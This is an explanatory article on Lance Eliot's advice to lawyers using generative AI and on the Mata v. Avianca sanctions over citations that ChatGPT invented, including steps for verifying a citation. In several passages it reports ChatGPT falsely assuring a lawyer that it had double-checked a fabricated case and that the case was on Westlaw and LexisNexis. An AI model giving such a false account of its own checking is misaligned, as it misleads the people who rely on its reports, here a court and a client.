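# Lance Eliot on lawyers using generative AI and fabricated case citations

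## Lance Eliot and the Mata v. Avianca case

Lance Eliot is an AI scientist and consultant who writes about artificial intelligence and the law. He encourages lawyers to use generative AI but tells them to check what it produces. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text by predicting likely continuations from patterns in its training data. In March 2023, two lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury suit in a New York federal court, filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented, which they had not checked. That June, a judge penalised them and their firm.

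Eliot's background is in computing. According to the National Law Review, he is an AI scientist and consultant who advises law firms through his company, Techbrium, and his Forbes column has had more than 8.1 million views. He was a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI lab, and has also worked as a technology executive and venture capitalist. He held a fellowship at CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, run jointly by Stanford's law school and computer science department. His CodeX biography mentions no law degree or legal practice. His consulting work gives him some commercial interest in law firms adopting AI.

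Eliot's work on AI and law predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020), he proposed seven levels of autonomy for legal reasoning software, adapting a scale the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. He argued that without such a scale, vendors could make false claims about their products and lawyers had no good way to judge them. *Practical Use Of Generative AI For Legal Services And Law Practices* (2023) uses a six-level version and places the AI tools then reaching law offices around the border between level 2, advanced legal technology, and level 3, semi-autonomous legal reasoning. He called full autonomy, level 5, a far distant goal. Between these two works, he wrote about 70 columns for the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The last one listed on his page there, from December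 2022, is titled "Lawyers wary of AI are missing the big picture".

Eliot devoted a Forbes column to the Mata case on 29 May 2023. This account of his views draws instead on articles he published elsewhere, mainly two from March 2023. These are *Practical Use*, dated 10 March, and *ChatGPT and Other AI Programs Aid and Muddle Access to Justice*, a commentary he wrote for the legal news site JURIST on 7 March. Both came out after the lawyers had filed their brief and before the airline challenged it, so they show what he was telling lawyers at the time, but not what he thought of the two lawyers or the penalty.

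### How generative AI invents a case

American lawyers support disputed points largely by citing past cases in which a court accepted them, because courts must follow the rulings of the courts above them and may give weight to rulings from elsewhere. A citation lets the judge and the other side find and read the case. One citation in the Mata brief was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which indicates a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, starting at page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The citation is called fabricated because no such decision exists.

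Citations are easy to imitate because their format is rigid. Eliot explained that the algorithm builds its text by selecting semi-randomly from the words likely to come next. This procedure does not include looking up cases. If a user asks for a federal decision about airlines and bankruptcy, a likely continuation is a pair of plausible party names followed by a volume number, an abbreviation, a page and a court, whether or not any court ever heard the dispute.

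Eliot gave a second explanation in the JURIST commentary, writing that the training data for such systems contained almost no genuine legal materials and that the systems were fairly likely to match on legal myths and fiction. The Varghese text suggests that he overstated this. It named real federal appeals judges and correctly cited several real decisions, though for points those decisions do not support. ChatGPT's training data evidently included a fair amount of legal text. The weakness was its method of recombining text without retrieving any particular document.

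"Hallucination" is the common name for invented content that an AI system presents as fact. Eliot wrote in the same commentary that he dislikes the word because it anthropomorphizes the software, but three days later he listed "AI hallucinations (made-up content)" among the risks for lawyers.

Asking the chatbot whether a case is real only makes it generate more text in the same way. When one of the Mata lawyers asked about Varghese, ChatGPT generated an apology, a statement that it had double-checked, and an assurance that the case was on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, pointed out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything. A reassuring yes is a common answer to that question in human dialogue, so the chatbot is likely to generate one. Verifying the output requires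 a source independent of the AI system that produced it.

### The brief and the missing cases

Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart struck his left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in a New York state court in February 2022, and the airline moved the case to federal court. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) details what followed.

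Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had brought the suit but was not admitted to practice in that federal court. His colleague Peter LoDuca became the attorney of record, while Schwartz kept doing all the substantive work. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata had taken nearly two and a half. Schwartz needed legal authority to support the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy, which began in May 2020, had paused the two-year limit.

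Schwartz first looked in Fastcase, the research service his firm paid for, but the firm's account had limited access to federal cases and he found nothing. He then tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". His first prompt asked for an argument that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and the reply stated that it had, without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT generated summaries and excerpts to match. Schwartz confirmed two of the cases in Fastcase, so he knew how to check a citation. He also searched for the full Varghese opinion but could not find it.

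LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. He had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the decisions it cited.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not locate most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it and later testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." Neither man withdrew the brief.

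The court ran its own search, failed to find several of the cases, and on 11 and 12 April ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for another week, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was on vacation.

On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit with copies or excerpts of all but one of the nine opinions. Schwartz had gone back to ChatGPT for the text. The affidavit attributed the material to an unnamed "online database", but Willison noticed that the first five attachments were scans of screenshots with a visible arrow from the ChatGPT interface. He wondered whether the second filing was a deliberate attempt to cover for the first. In late May he tried to get ChatGPT to expand the fake Varghese citation into a full case. He had trouble doing so without obvious warnings, although one prompt later worked some of the time. His test cannot settle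 whether the filing was a deliberate cover-up, since the software may have changed in the meantime.

Schwartz had drafted the affidavit for LoDuca's signature, and Castel found no evidence that LoDuca asked Schwartz any questions before swearing to it. Reading the attached opinions would have given him reason to ask. The Varghese opinion begins as a wrongful death claim by Susan Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Another fake opinion, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent and seems to confuse the District of Columbia with Washington state.

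The next day, Avianca's lawyers wrote to the court that they had searched for two of the cases by docket number and found different cases. On 4 May the judge ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, which are court penalties for misconduct. Schwartz did not disclose until 25 May that the decisions had come from ChatGPT.

Larry Neumeister of the Associated Press reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them into citing* (2023) that Schwartz apologised at the 8 June hearing and said he had "failed miserably" to follow up on the citations. LoDuca said it had never dawned on him that a case was bogus. The firm's lawyer, Ronald Minkoff, argued that the filing resulted from carelessness, not bad faith, because Schwartz had thought he was using a standard search engine.

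### What the judge punished

On 22 June the judge imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send his ruling to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. He kept the sum low because he believed their remorse, they had no disciplinary record, and the publicity had already done much to deter similar conduct. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* noted that the court also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

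Castel based the penalty on Rule 11, the federal civil rule under which anyone who signs a court paper vouches for it after reasonable inquiry. A lawyer can also violate the rule by continuing to rely on a paper after learning that it is wrong. Castel did not penalize anyone simply for using ChatGPT, and wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about a lawyer's getting help from a reliable AI tool. He also cited New York's version of the duty of candor, which requires lawyers not to mislead a court and to correct false statements they have already made to it. Lawyers owe a separate duty of competence, which covers the knowledge and skill the work needs, including knowledge of relevant technology.

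Minkoff's distinction between carelessness and bad faith mattered a great deal because the judge in Mata raised the issue of sanctions himself. When the opposing side asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and if he does not, unreasonable conduct is enough for a penalty. The lawyers in Mata had no such grace period, and when a judge raises the issue, the appeals court above him requires a finding of subjective bad faith, which excludes honest mistakes, even serious ones. Bad faith includes knowingly making a false statement and conscious avoidance, in which a person is aware of a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

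Judge Castel found that Schwartz's violation lay in the affidavit of 25 April. Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research would merely have been "objectively unreasonable". But by late April Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, had understood that the court could not find the cases either, and had himself failed to find Varghese. The affidavit he drafted mentioned neither that failure nor ChatGPT. His later explanations also counted against him. He swore in May that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, then conceded at the hearing that it had been his research. He also gave conflicting accounts of when he had asked the chatbot whether Varghese was real. In May he implied that its answer had misled him before he filed, but in June he said that he had asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the case was fake.

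There is reason to doubt that Schwartz still believed in the cases in April. His theory that Varghese might be unpublished is hard to reconcile with its citation to the Federal Reporter, a series of published decisions. He testified that he took "F.3d" to mean "federal district, third department". The judge did not believe that a lawyer with some 30 years in litigation would think this, and Schwartz gave the correct meaning later in the same hearing.

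Judge Castel did find that LoDuca had violated Rule 11 with the original brief. LoDuca signed it without making any inquiry, though he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and that the firm's research tools were limited. Castel concluded that this was bad faith, whereas an inadequate inquiry might have been only unreasonable. Swearing to the April affidavit with no basis was a further violation, and Castel treated LoDuca's lie about the vacation as more evidence of bad faith.

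The first error was punishable in LoDuca's case, but most of the ruling concerns what the lawyers did after 15 March. The judge wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. The firm disagreed with the finding of bad faith. In a statement that the ABA Journal quoted, it said its lawyers had made a "good-faith mistake" in failing to believe that technology could make up cases. That may fairly describe Schwartz's conduct on 1 March, although his testimony leaves open whether he had already searched for Varghese by then and failed to find it. A good-faith mistake does not explain why he didn't mention that search on 25 April, after the court had asked him for the case.

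## What Eliot advises lawyers to do

Most of Eliot's March 2023 JURIST commentary is about members of the public who ask chatbots for legal advice. In a short passage for lawyers, he wrote that ChatGPT could greatly speed up drafting, but that lawyers would have to review each draft closely and correct its errors and falsehoods. He warned that some of the "facts" in such text are "entirely fabricated". He gave fuller advice in *Practical Use*, written for the legal technology directory LawNext.

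### Whether to use generative AI

Eliot predicted in *Practical Use* that lawyers "versed in AI are bound to overtake" those who are not. He called the idea that AI was about to replace lawyers a half-truth at best. In the near term, he expected AI to be a semi-autonomous tool, and lawyers would have to know when and how to use it. A lawyer who did not know the software might rely on it where it was weak, or neglect it where it would have helped a client.

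Eliot's case for lawyers using generative AI went beyond faster drafting. He expected clients to consult a chatbot before they arrived, and some to come with mistaken ideas about the law, much as patients now bring their own diagnoses to a doctor. A lawyer familiar with the software would be better prepared for them. Clients would also need advice about their own AI products. If a company's chatbot miscalculates what customers owe, the company may face legal claims, and a lawyer who understands the software can warn it beforehand. Eliot thought demand for lawyers might well rise in the near term, because people would learn more about their rights from chatbots.

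Eliot offered no figures for any of this, and his prediction differs between the two articles. In the JURIST version, the advantage goes to lawyers who use generative AI, while in *Practical Use* it goes to lawyers who are versed in it. Mata is a counterexample to the first version, since Schwartz used ChatGPT and was penalized. Many others have had similar trouble, and Damien Charlotin now keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, as Amanda Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Mata doesn't contradict the second version, because Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before and mistook it for a search engine. But the second version is hard to disprove, because whenever a lawyer gets into trouble with AI, one can say afterwards that he was not versed in it.

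A proper test of Eliot's forecast would compare similar firms that did and did not adopt AI, by income, hours worked or results for clients. The published survey figures measure expectations instead. TaxProf Blog's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2025) quotes a Forbes article in which nearly 73% of legal experts planned to bring AI into their daily work, and 65% of law firms agreed that "effective use" of generative AI would separate successful firms from unsuccessful ones within five years. The word "effective" makes the firms' forecast hard to disprove, as "versed" does Eliot's, because any firm that fails with AI can be said to have used it ineffectively.

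Jordan Furlong, a legal industry analyst, is gloomier about the profession's future. He predicted that lawyers will no longer be indispensable because generative AI tools can do their work faster and at a lower cost, according to ABA Journal's *In ABA Techshow keynote, Jordan Furlong says lawyers need to level up* (2026). Furlong and Eliot could both be right, since lawyers who use AI could outdo their colleagues while the profession as a whole loses work to software. Eliot's advice would then still be sound for an individual lawyer, but any rise in demand would be temporary.

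The Boston Bar Association's *ChatGPT Is Not a Lawyer* rejects the advice, calling it a mistake to use generic programs like ChatGPT for legal matters at all. It says their makers designed them to please the user, not to do accurate legal research. This is a good objection to asking ChatGPT for cases, but a weaker one to having it shorten or reword a text the lawyer supplies.

### Which tasks to use it for

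Eliot recommended five uses of generative AI: brainstorming about a legal matter, drafting, reviewing documents, summarizing them, and turning legal language into plain language. He thought they suited almost any part of a law practice. His list of 13 areas includes contracts, courts and trials, and e-discovery, which is the search for electronic evidence in a lawsuit.

Eliot's list of areas includes legal research, but finding cases is not one of the five uses, and he did not warn against it. Schwartz's first prompt asked only for an argument, which was close to the brainstorming that Eliot recommended. The trouble began when Schwartz then asked for case law.

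Some of the five uses are much easier to check than others, a difference Eliot did not discuss. A lawyer who asks for a summary or a plain-language version already has the original document to compare it with. Brainstorming and drafting can produce new claims about the law, which the lawyer has to check against other sources.

However, using the software can put confidential information at risk. A lawyer who wants it to summarize a contract must first give it the contract, and Eliot warned in JURIST that most providers' licenses let them use what people type for further training. In *Practical Use* he wrote that lawyers have a "double duty" to avoid such traps themselves, including leaks of client information, and to advise their clients on avoiding them. On 30 March 2023 he devoted a Forbes column to whether ChatGPT might undermine attorney-client privilege, the rule that protects confidential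 communications between lawyers and their clients.

### How much law the software had seen

The Varghese text counts against Eliot's claim in JURIST that the training data contained almost no genuine legal materials, as do other parts of the same commentary. He described the training data as wide-ranging content from across the internet and wrote that anyone with a search engine can easily find legal materials there. He did not explain why the training would have missed them.

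He then asked how software with so little exposure to law could narrowly pass a bar exam, the test for a license to practice. He answered that it had matched patterns in practice exams and past exams that people had posted online. That may explain the scores, but those exams are full of law, which is hard to reconcile with his claim of "almost none." OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders cannot measure how much legal text it contained.

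The mistake matters because it suggests the wrong remedy. If ChatGPT invented cases because it had seen too few real ones, training it on more case law should largely fix the problem. Nick Hafen, who heads legal technology education at Brigham Young University Law School, gave a different explanation in ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem?* He called large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, "prediction engines, not search engines". A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that the gap is architectural and that the next training run won't solve it. LexisNexis, which also posted the commentary, sells legal research tools and so benefits from this conclusion.

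Hafen did see value in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents from a database and uses them to generate its answer. He said this significantly reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and that users still need to confirm the output. A lawyer who accepted Eliot's explanation might be too easily reassured by a vendor who had trained its product on millions of cases. It would be more useful to ask whether the product retrieves the cases it cites and lets the lawyer open them.

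### How to treat the output

Eliot's column of 29 May 2023 sorted the ways generative AI goes wrong into several kinds. An online guide from the Nova Scotia Community College (NSCC) quotes four of them: errors, falsehoods, biases and glitches. Eliot's examples there come from everyday life, and the legal examples below are not his.

Eliot's example of an error is a statement that two plus two equals five. In a law office, the software might miscount the days to a filing deadline. For a falsehood, he imagined the software stating that Abraham Lincoln lived from 1948 to 2010, when he lived from 1809 to 1865. A fabricated citation is also a falsehood, and so is attributing a real decision to the wrong court.

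Eliot's example of bias is the claim that an old dog cannot learn new tricks, a prejudice the software might have picked up from its training data. A legal equivalent would be a memo that treats a witness as unreliable merely because she is 80. He uses "glitch" to mean a plausible answer that suddenly switches to an irrelevant verbatim quotation from some earlier source. For example, a draft lease might break off into a clause from an unrelated company's loan agreement.

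A careful reader will probably notice the loan clause and can recount the days, but falsehoods are harder to catch. Errors in Lincoln's dates are easy to spot because most readers know roughly when he lived, but few lawyers would know from memory whether the Eleventh Circuit decided a case called Varghese in 2019. Eliot pointed out that the software's output is usually fluent and reads as though a person wrote it, so readers get little warning from the style.

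This exposes a gap in his March advice. He told lawyers to review a draft closely and correct any errors they found, but neither March article explains how to find errors or tells lawyers to look up each cited case in a legal database. A lawyer could follow his advice carefully and still file a brief citing *Varghese*. *Practical Use* lists 11 limitations, and a close reading would also miss several of the others. A lawyer can spot a logical fallacy by reading the draft, but can detect plagiarism and copyright infringement only by comparing it with other texts.

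The May column advises users more generally to know their own limitations and those of their tools. As NSCC quotes it, Eliot wanted them to ask what a tool can and cannot do, what it is good for and what its pitfalls are. Schwartz misunderstood what ChatGPT could do, believing it was a "super search engine", and the rule would have helped him only if he had known that he needed to ask.

EDRM's *The Future Is Now* (2025), which urges trial lawyers and judges to embrace generative AI, similarly advises lawyers to verify all AI output as they have always verified the work of paralegals and young associates. This comparison is useful because it puts responsibility on the supervising lawyer, but it could also mislead. A lawyer who doubts a junior's citation can ask where it came from and usually get an informative answer, whereas ChatGPT falsely assured Schwartz that Varghese was real when he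 asked about it.

Eliot objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a mind that normally perceives the facts and has had a lapse. In JURIST he called generative AI a "stochastic parrot", a common phrase in the field for software that mimics human language with some randomness and without understanding. In *Practical Use* he warned that it is all too easy to ascribe human intelligence to such software. His objection matters in practice because the software generates true and false sentences by the same process, and a lawyer who thinks of the false ones as lapses may expect it to notice them when asked.

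### Who is responsible at each level

Eliot's scale of AI legal reasoning helps determine who is responsible when the output is wrong. Eliot distinguished automation, in which software assists a human's legal reasoning, from autonomy, in which software reasons about the law unaided and about as well as a person versed in it. Software at levels 1 to 3 only assists, and autonomy starts at level 4.

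In a companion paper, *Authorized and Unauthorized Practices of Law* (2020), he applied the scale to the American rules that reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers. He picked out nine features of legal practice, such as giving legal advice and owing a client a duty of care, and judged whether each would apply to an AI system at each level. The table gives his answers for four of them. He gave the same answers for duty of care and for exposure to malpractice claims.

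| Level | What the software does | Gives legal advice? | Owes a duty of care and is open to malpractice claims? | Has legal liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the work is on paper | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 1 | Simple assistance, such as word processing | No | No | No |
| 2 | Advanced assistance, such as predicting case outcomes | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous legal reasoning | Yes | No | Likely |
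| 4 | Autonomous reasoning in a limited area of law | Yes | Likely | Likely |
| 5 | Autonomous reasoning in all areas of law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Superhuman legal reasoning | "Yes plus" | Yes | Yes |

*Practical Use* placed the tools of 2023 around the border between levels 2 and 3, where the software has no duty of care and no exposure to malpractice claims. The grid implies, but does not state, that a lawyer who uses such a tool for a client bears both alone.

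Level 3 is awkward because the software gives legal advice without owing anyone a duty of care. A lawyer who uses the software to advise a client owes that duty, but nobody in the grid owes it to a member of the public who consults the software directly. Eliot worried about direct use by the public in JURIST, where he wrote that a chatbot is likely to answer a layperson's legal question with little sign that the answer is unreliable. He mentioned a vendor's plan for an AI system to give people instructions through headphones as they represented themselves in court. The vendor dropped the plan, partly because of the rules against unauthorized practice of law. Eliot expected those rules to change as the software improved, but wrote that "we aren't there yet".

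The grid is less clear about liability. It lists liability at level 3 as "likely" without specifying who would pay. For levels 5 and 6, Eliot left open whether an AI system can be held accountable or whether responsibility would fall on the people who developed or fielded it. He presented the grid as a "strawman" for later research and admitted that labels such as "likely" and "partial" were somewhat ill-defined.

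The levels are also loosely defined. Eliot had no precise test for telling level 2 from level 3 and relied on reasonableness. He ruled out fractional levels such as 2.5, although his 2023 description of tools on the border comes close to one. He accepted that the same law office might use level 2 software for one task and level 3 software for another.

A more serious shortcoming for a lawyer checking a draft is that, up to level 3, the scale ranks software by how much of the reasoning it does, not by how often it is right. At level 3 of the car industry's scale, which Eliot adapted, the driver must be ready to take over when the system requests it. Eliot's level 3 lacks this safeguard, and ChatGPT gave Schwartz no signal that he should step in and check Varghese. A lawyer using a tool of this kind has to assume that any citation might need checking.

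## How to check a citation, and who answers for it

Eliot told lawyers to review AI drafts closely and correct the errors, but not how to find them. For a case citation, the work comes down to five steps:

1. Find the case in a database independent of the AI system that supplied it.
2. Match the party names, court, year, volume, page and docket number, which is the number a court gives each case it opens.
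3. Read the opinion in that database.
4. Confirm each quotation, and confirm that the decision supports the point.
5. Check that no later ruling has overturned or weakened it.

The *Varghese* citation fails at step 1. Other citations in the Mata papers would have survived that step and failed a later one.

### Looking up Varghese

A lawyer who looks up 925 F.3d 1339 finds a page from the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. Richard Stevens, a lawyer, pointed out in Mind Matters' *Lawyer Hammered for Using ChatGPT* that the case deals with abortion law. Judge Castel ran the same check and reported in his *Order to Show Cause* (2023) that neither Westlaw nor Lexis had *Varghese*. The table compares the fake opinion with what he found.

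| Detail | Fake opinion | Actual records |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Varghese | No party of that name in the Eleventh Circuit since at least 2010 |
| Volume and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | Part of *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts at page 1291 |
| Court | Eleventh Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
| Year | 2019 | 2019 |
| Docket number | 18-13694 | *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges | Jordan, Rosenbaum, Higginbotham | All real, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit |

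A judge from a different court is weak evidence that a citation is fake, since federal appeals judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts. The page number is much stronger evidence. A citation gives the page on which a decision begins, and *J.D. v. Azar* begins 48 pages before the page cited.

This check does not require an expensive subscription. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where you can look up a published decision by its citation. In a declaration that Stevens quoted, he also conceded that he could have gone to a bar association library or a colleague with Westlaw and Lexis.

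Checking only some of a citation's details is risky, because a fake citation can share them with a real case. The fake *Petersen v. Iran Air* had the citation 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012). A real decision from that court and year begins on that page, but it is *United States v. ISS Marine Services*. A search by name can also mislead. The *Varghese* text cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision. The real case of that name is a 1996 Supreme Court decision about damages for a relative's death.

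A search can miss a real case, because databases differ in coverage and some decisions never appear in the printed reporters. If a search finds nothing, the lawyer can check the court's own docket or ask its clerk, as Castel did. If the case still can't be found, it should not go in the brief.

### Reading the opinion

The lawyer has to read the opinion in the database, since a chatbot can generate a fake opinion as easily as a fake citation. A better imitation might lack the warning signs in the *Varghese* text, which breaks off without a conclusion and contains legal analysis that Castel called "gibberish".

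The real cases for which the *Varghese* text gave correct citations would pass the first two steps. One is *In re Rimstat*, which the text cited on the bankruptcy stay, the automatic halt to claims against a bankrupt debtor, but the real decision concerns penalties for a lawyer's misconduct. The text also attributed a quotation about the purpose of the Montreal Convention to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*. The quoted words do not appear in that decision and could hardly have done so, because the Supreme Court decided *Tseng* in January 1999 and the treaty dates from that May.

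Stevens noticed that the Mata brief gave almost no pinpoint citations, which give the exact page that supports a point. A lawyer has to open the decision to find that page, so one who always supplies pinpoints will discover most fabricated cases.

For the last step, Westlaw and Lexis each offer a citator, a tool that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that reversed or criticized it. Castel mentioned a 1993 case in which a judge admonished a lawyer for not disclosing that an appeals court had vacated the only decision he cited.

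### Why asking the chatbot again does not work

A chatbot can repeat its own error when asked a follow-up question. In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, who work in computer science, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, described asking ChatGPT 3.5 for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog. It cited a real case, but one about medical malpractice from the Texas Supreme Court. When they asked for a newspaper-style article about the case, the chatbot built on its first answer and generated a report of a Tennessee appeals court ruling on barking.

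The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Research summarized in Anna Conley's *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI* (2025) found that language models often accept a false legal premise in a prompt and overstate their confidence in the reply. Schwartz's request for "specific holdings" implied that such holdings existed.

Asking a different chatbot is not much better if it also answers without looking anything up. A chatbot that searches the web can help by linking to the decision, but the lawyer still has to read it.

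### Who is responsible

Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into their legal arguments, which must rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law and cannot support an argument for changing it. The rule leaves room for honest error, and he quoted an appeals court as saying that merely incorrect statements of law do not justify a penalty.

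The signer cannot hand this duty to a colleague. LoDuca trusted Schwartz because they had worked together for more than 25 years, but he still had to make some inquiry himself. Castel penalized both LoDuca and Schwartz, although Schwartz had not signed the brief. He also penalized their firm, because Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.

Lawyers also answer to the authorities that license them, which can suspend or disbar them. Most states base their professional conduct rules on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which John Browning and Ray Brescia reprint in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. The opinion is guidance, and each state decides which rules bind its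 lawyers.

The committee wrote that competence doesn't require lawyers to become AI experts, but they must reasonably understand what the particular tool can and cannot do. Schwartz, who thought ChatGPT was a search engine, would have failed that test. On candor, the committee wrote that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can involve misrepresentation. Lawyers must therefore review AI output before filing it and correct any false citations, misleading arguments and omissions of controlling authority (decisions the court has to follow).

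The committee also said that lawyers who manage a firm must set clear policies on AI, and that supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that colleagues and staff comply with their professional duties. It suggested labeling AI-generated material in the firm's files so that later users know it may be unreliable. A label on Schwartz's draft would have given LoDuca a reason to ask questions.

The five steps test only what is in the draft. If the software misses the best case for a client, the brief can be poor even if every citation is correct. Conley argues that Rule 11 is too blunt to deal with this kind of failure and that the duty of competence has to cover it. Lawyers therefore have to do some research of their own as well as check the software's.

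### How much checking is enough

Under Formal Opinion 512, the right amount of independent checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, if a lawyer uses AI to summarize many long contracts, and has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of the contracts and found them accurate, she may not have to read all the rest. The committee added that a tool built for legal work, or a task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with the tool.

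Sampling is sensible for contracts, but it is a poor way to check citations in a brief. If a tool gets 99 citations in 100 right and its errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one. A lawyer who tested the tool on ten citations would probably find nothing wrong. One fabricated case can bring a penalty, and looking up 30 cases is far less work than reading thousands of pages of contracts. The committee's separate instruction to review citations before filing also supports checking every one.

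The committee's own evidence also gives reason to doubt the suggestion that legal tools may need less checking. In a footnote, the committee cited a Stanford study that found leading legal research companies' AI tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Conley explains that this range includes incomplete and poorly sourced answers as well as false ones, so it is not a rate of invented cases. But a real case cited for the wrong point can also mislead a court, and Conley advises lawyers to err on the side of caution with new legal tools.

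Lawyers must also protect client confidentiality when they check citations. The committee wrote that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a tool that learns from what users enter. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Looking up a citation in a legal database avoids this problem because the lawyer only has to enter the citation.

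### Correcting an error after filing

Under the duty of candor, a lawyer who discovers a false citation after filing must correct it. In practice, the lawyer should check every other citation in the document, tell the court which ones are false, and withdraw or replace them without waiting for an order. The Mata lawyers never did this, even after admitting that the cases were fake.

The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm handled a similar problem much better. In their first brief on sanctions, they accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities, but they caught the mistake and corrected it themselves. Castel called the mistake innocent.

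Mark Fucile, a lawyer who specializes in professional responsibility, compared later cases in *Fessing Up*. In Colorado, a young lawyer named Crabill falsely blamed an intern when a judge questioned his citations. Six days after the hearing, he admitted using ChatGPT, and the state disciplined him. In *United States v. Cohen*, a New York case, a different lawyer named Schwartz apologized for an honest mistake. The court believed him and imposed no sanction. An apology does not always prevent a sanction, however. A Massachusetts court said it appreciated another lawyer's prompt apology but still fined him $2,000.

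Fucile also warned that an error may set the lawyer's interests against the client's, since the client may have a claim against the lawyer. Sometimes the client can agree to keep the lawyer, but in other cases the lawyer has to withdraw. He expects that lawyers will find it harder to plead ignorance as more of them learn about fabricated citations. A court can infer knowledge from the circumstances, so a lawyer who files unchecked AI research may eventually be accused of knowingly making a false statement from the start.

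### The dispute over certification orders

Some judges issue certification orders, which require people filing court papers to disclose AI use, attest that someone checked the output, or both. Eliot's March 2023 articles predate these orders and do not show his view of them.

Judge Brantley Starr, of a federal court in Texas, issued the first such order on 30 May 2023. Reason's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduced it that day. Lawyers had to certify that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI-drafted language against "print reporters or traditional legal databases". Starr thought the software was useful for tasks such as form divorces and anticipating a judge's questions, but not for briefs. A lawyer who believed a platform was reliable enough could ask him for an exception.

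Starr had begun drafting the order before the Mata case made the news. He told Bloomberg Law for *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT's Debut* (2023) that he realized from the case that his wording would have let lawyers use ChatGPT to check ChatGPT, so he changed it to require traditional sources. He seems to have done this before publication, since the version he posted on 30 May already included the requirement. He later extended the order to people representing themselves and required both they and lawyers to provide the certificate when they first appeared in a case.

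Other judges soon issued their own orders, with different demands. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required disclosure of any kind of AI, not just generative AI. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade was mainly concerned with confidentiality and wanted lawyers to identify the passages AI had drafted. By November 2023, he had received no notices. He believed that lawyers were complying, but he would also have received no notices if they were using AI without disclosing it.

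Grossman, Grimm and Brown argued that these orders were unnecessary because Rule 11 and the ethics rules already covered the misconduct. They also thought the orders were often unclear, so a lawyer might not know whether to report using Grammarly, or a legal database with AI features that carry no risk of inventing cases. They said disclosure could reveal legal strategy, and that the differences between judges' orders added cost and confusion. They preferred court-wide rules adopted after public comment, along with public warnings about the risks. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, was less worried about inconsistency and told Bloomberg Law that lawyers were used to many different standing orders.

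Mata partly supports both sides. An order like Starr's would have warned Schwartz that ChatGPT could invent cases and specified how to check them, neither of which Rule 11 does. But LoDuca had already signed the brief under penalty of perjury, and there is little reason to think he would have taken another certificate more seriously. The orders are probably most useful as warnings to people who do not know the risk.

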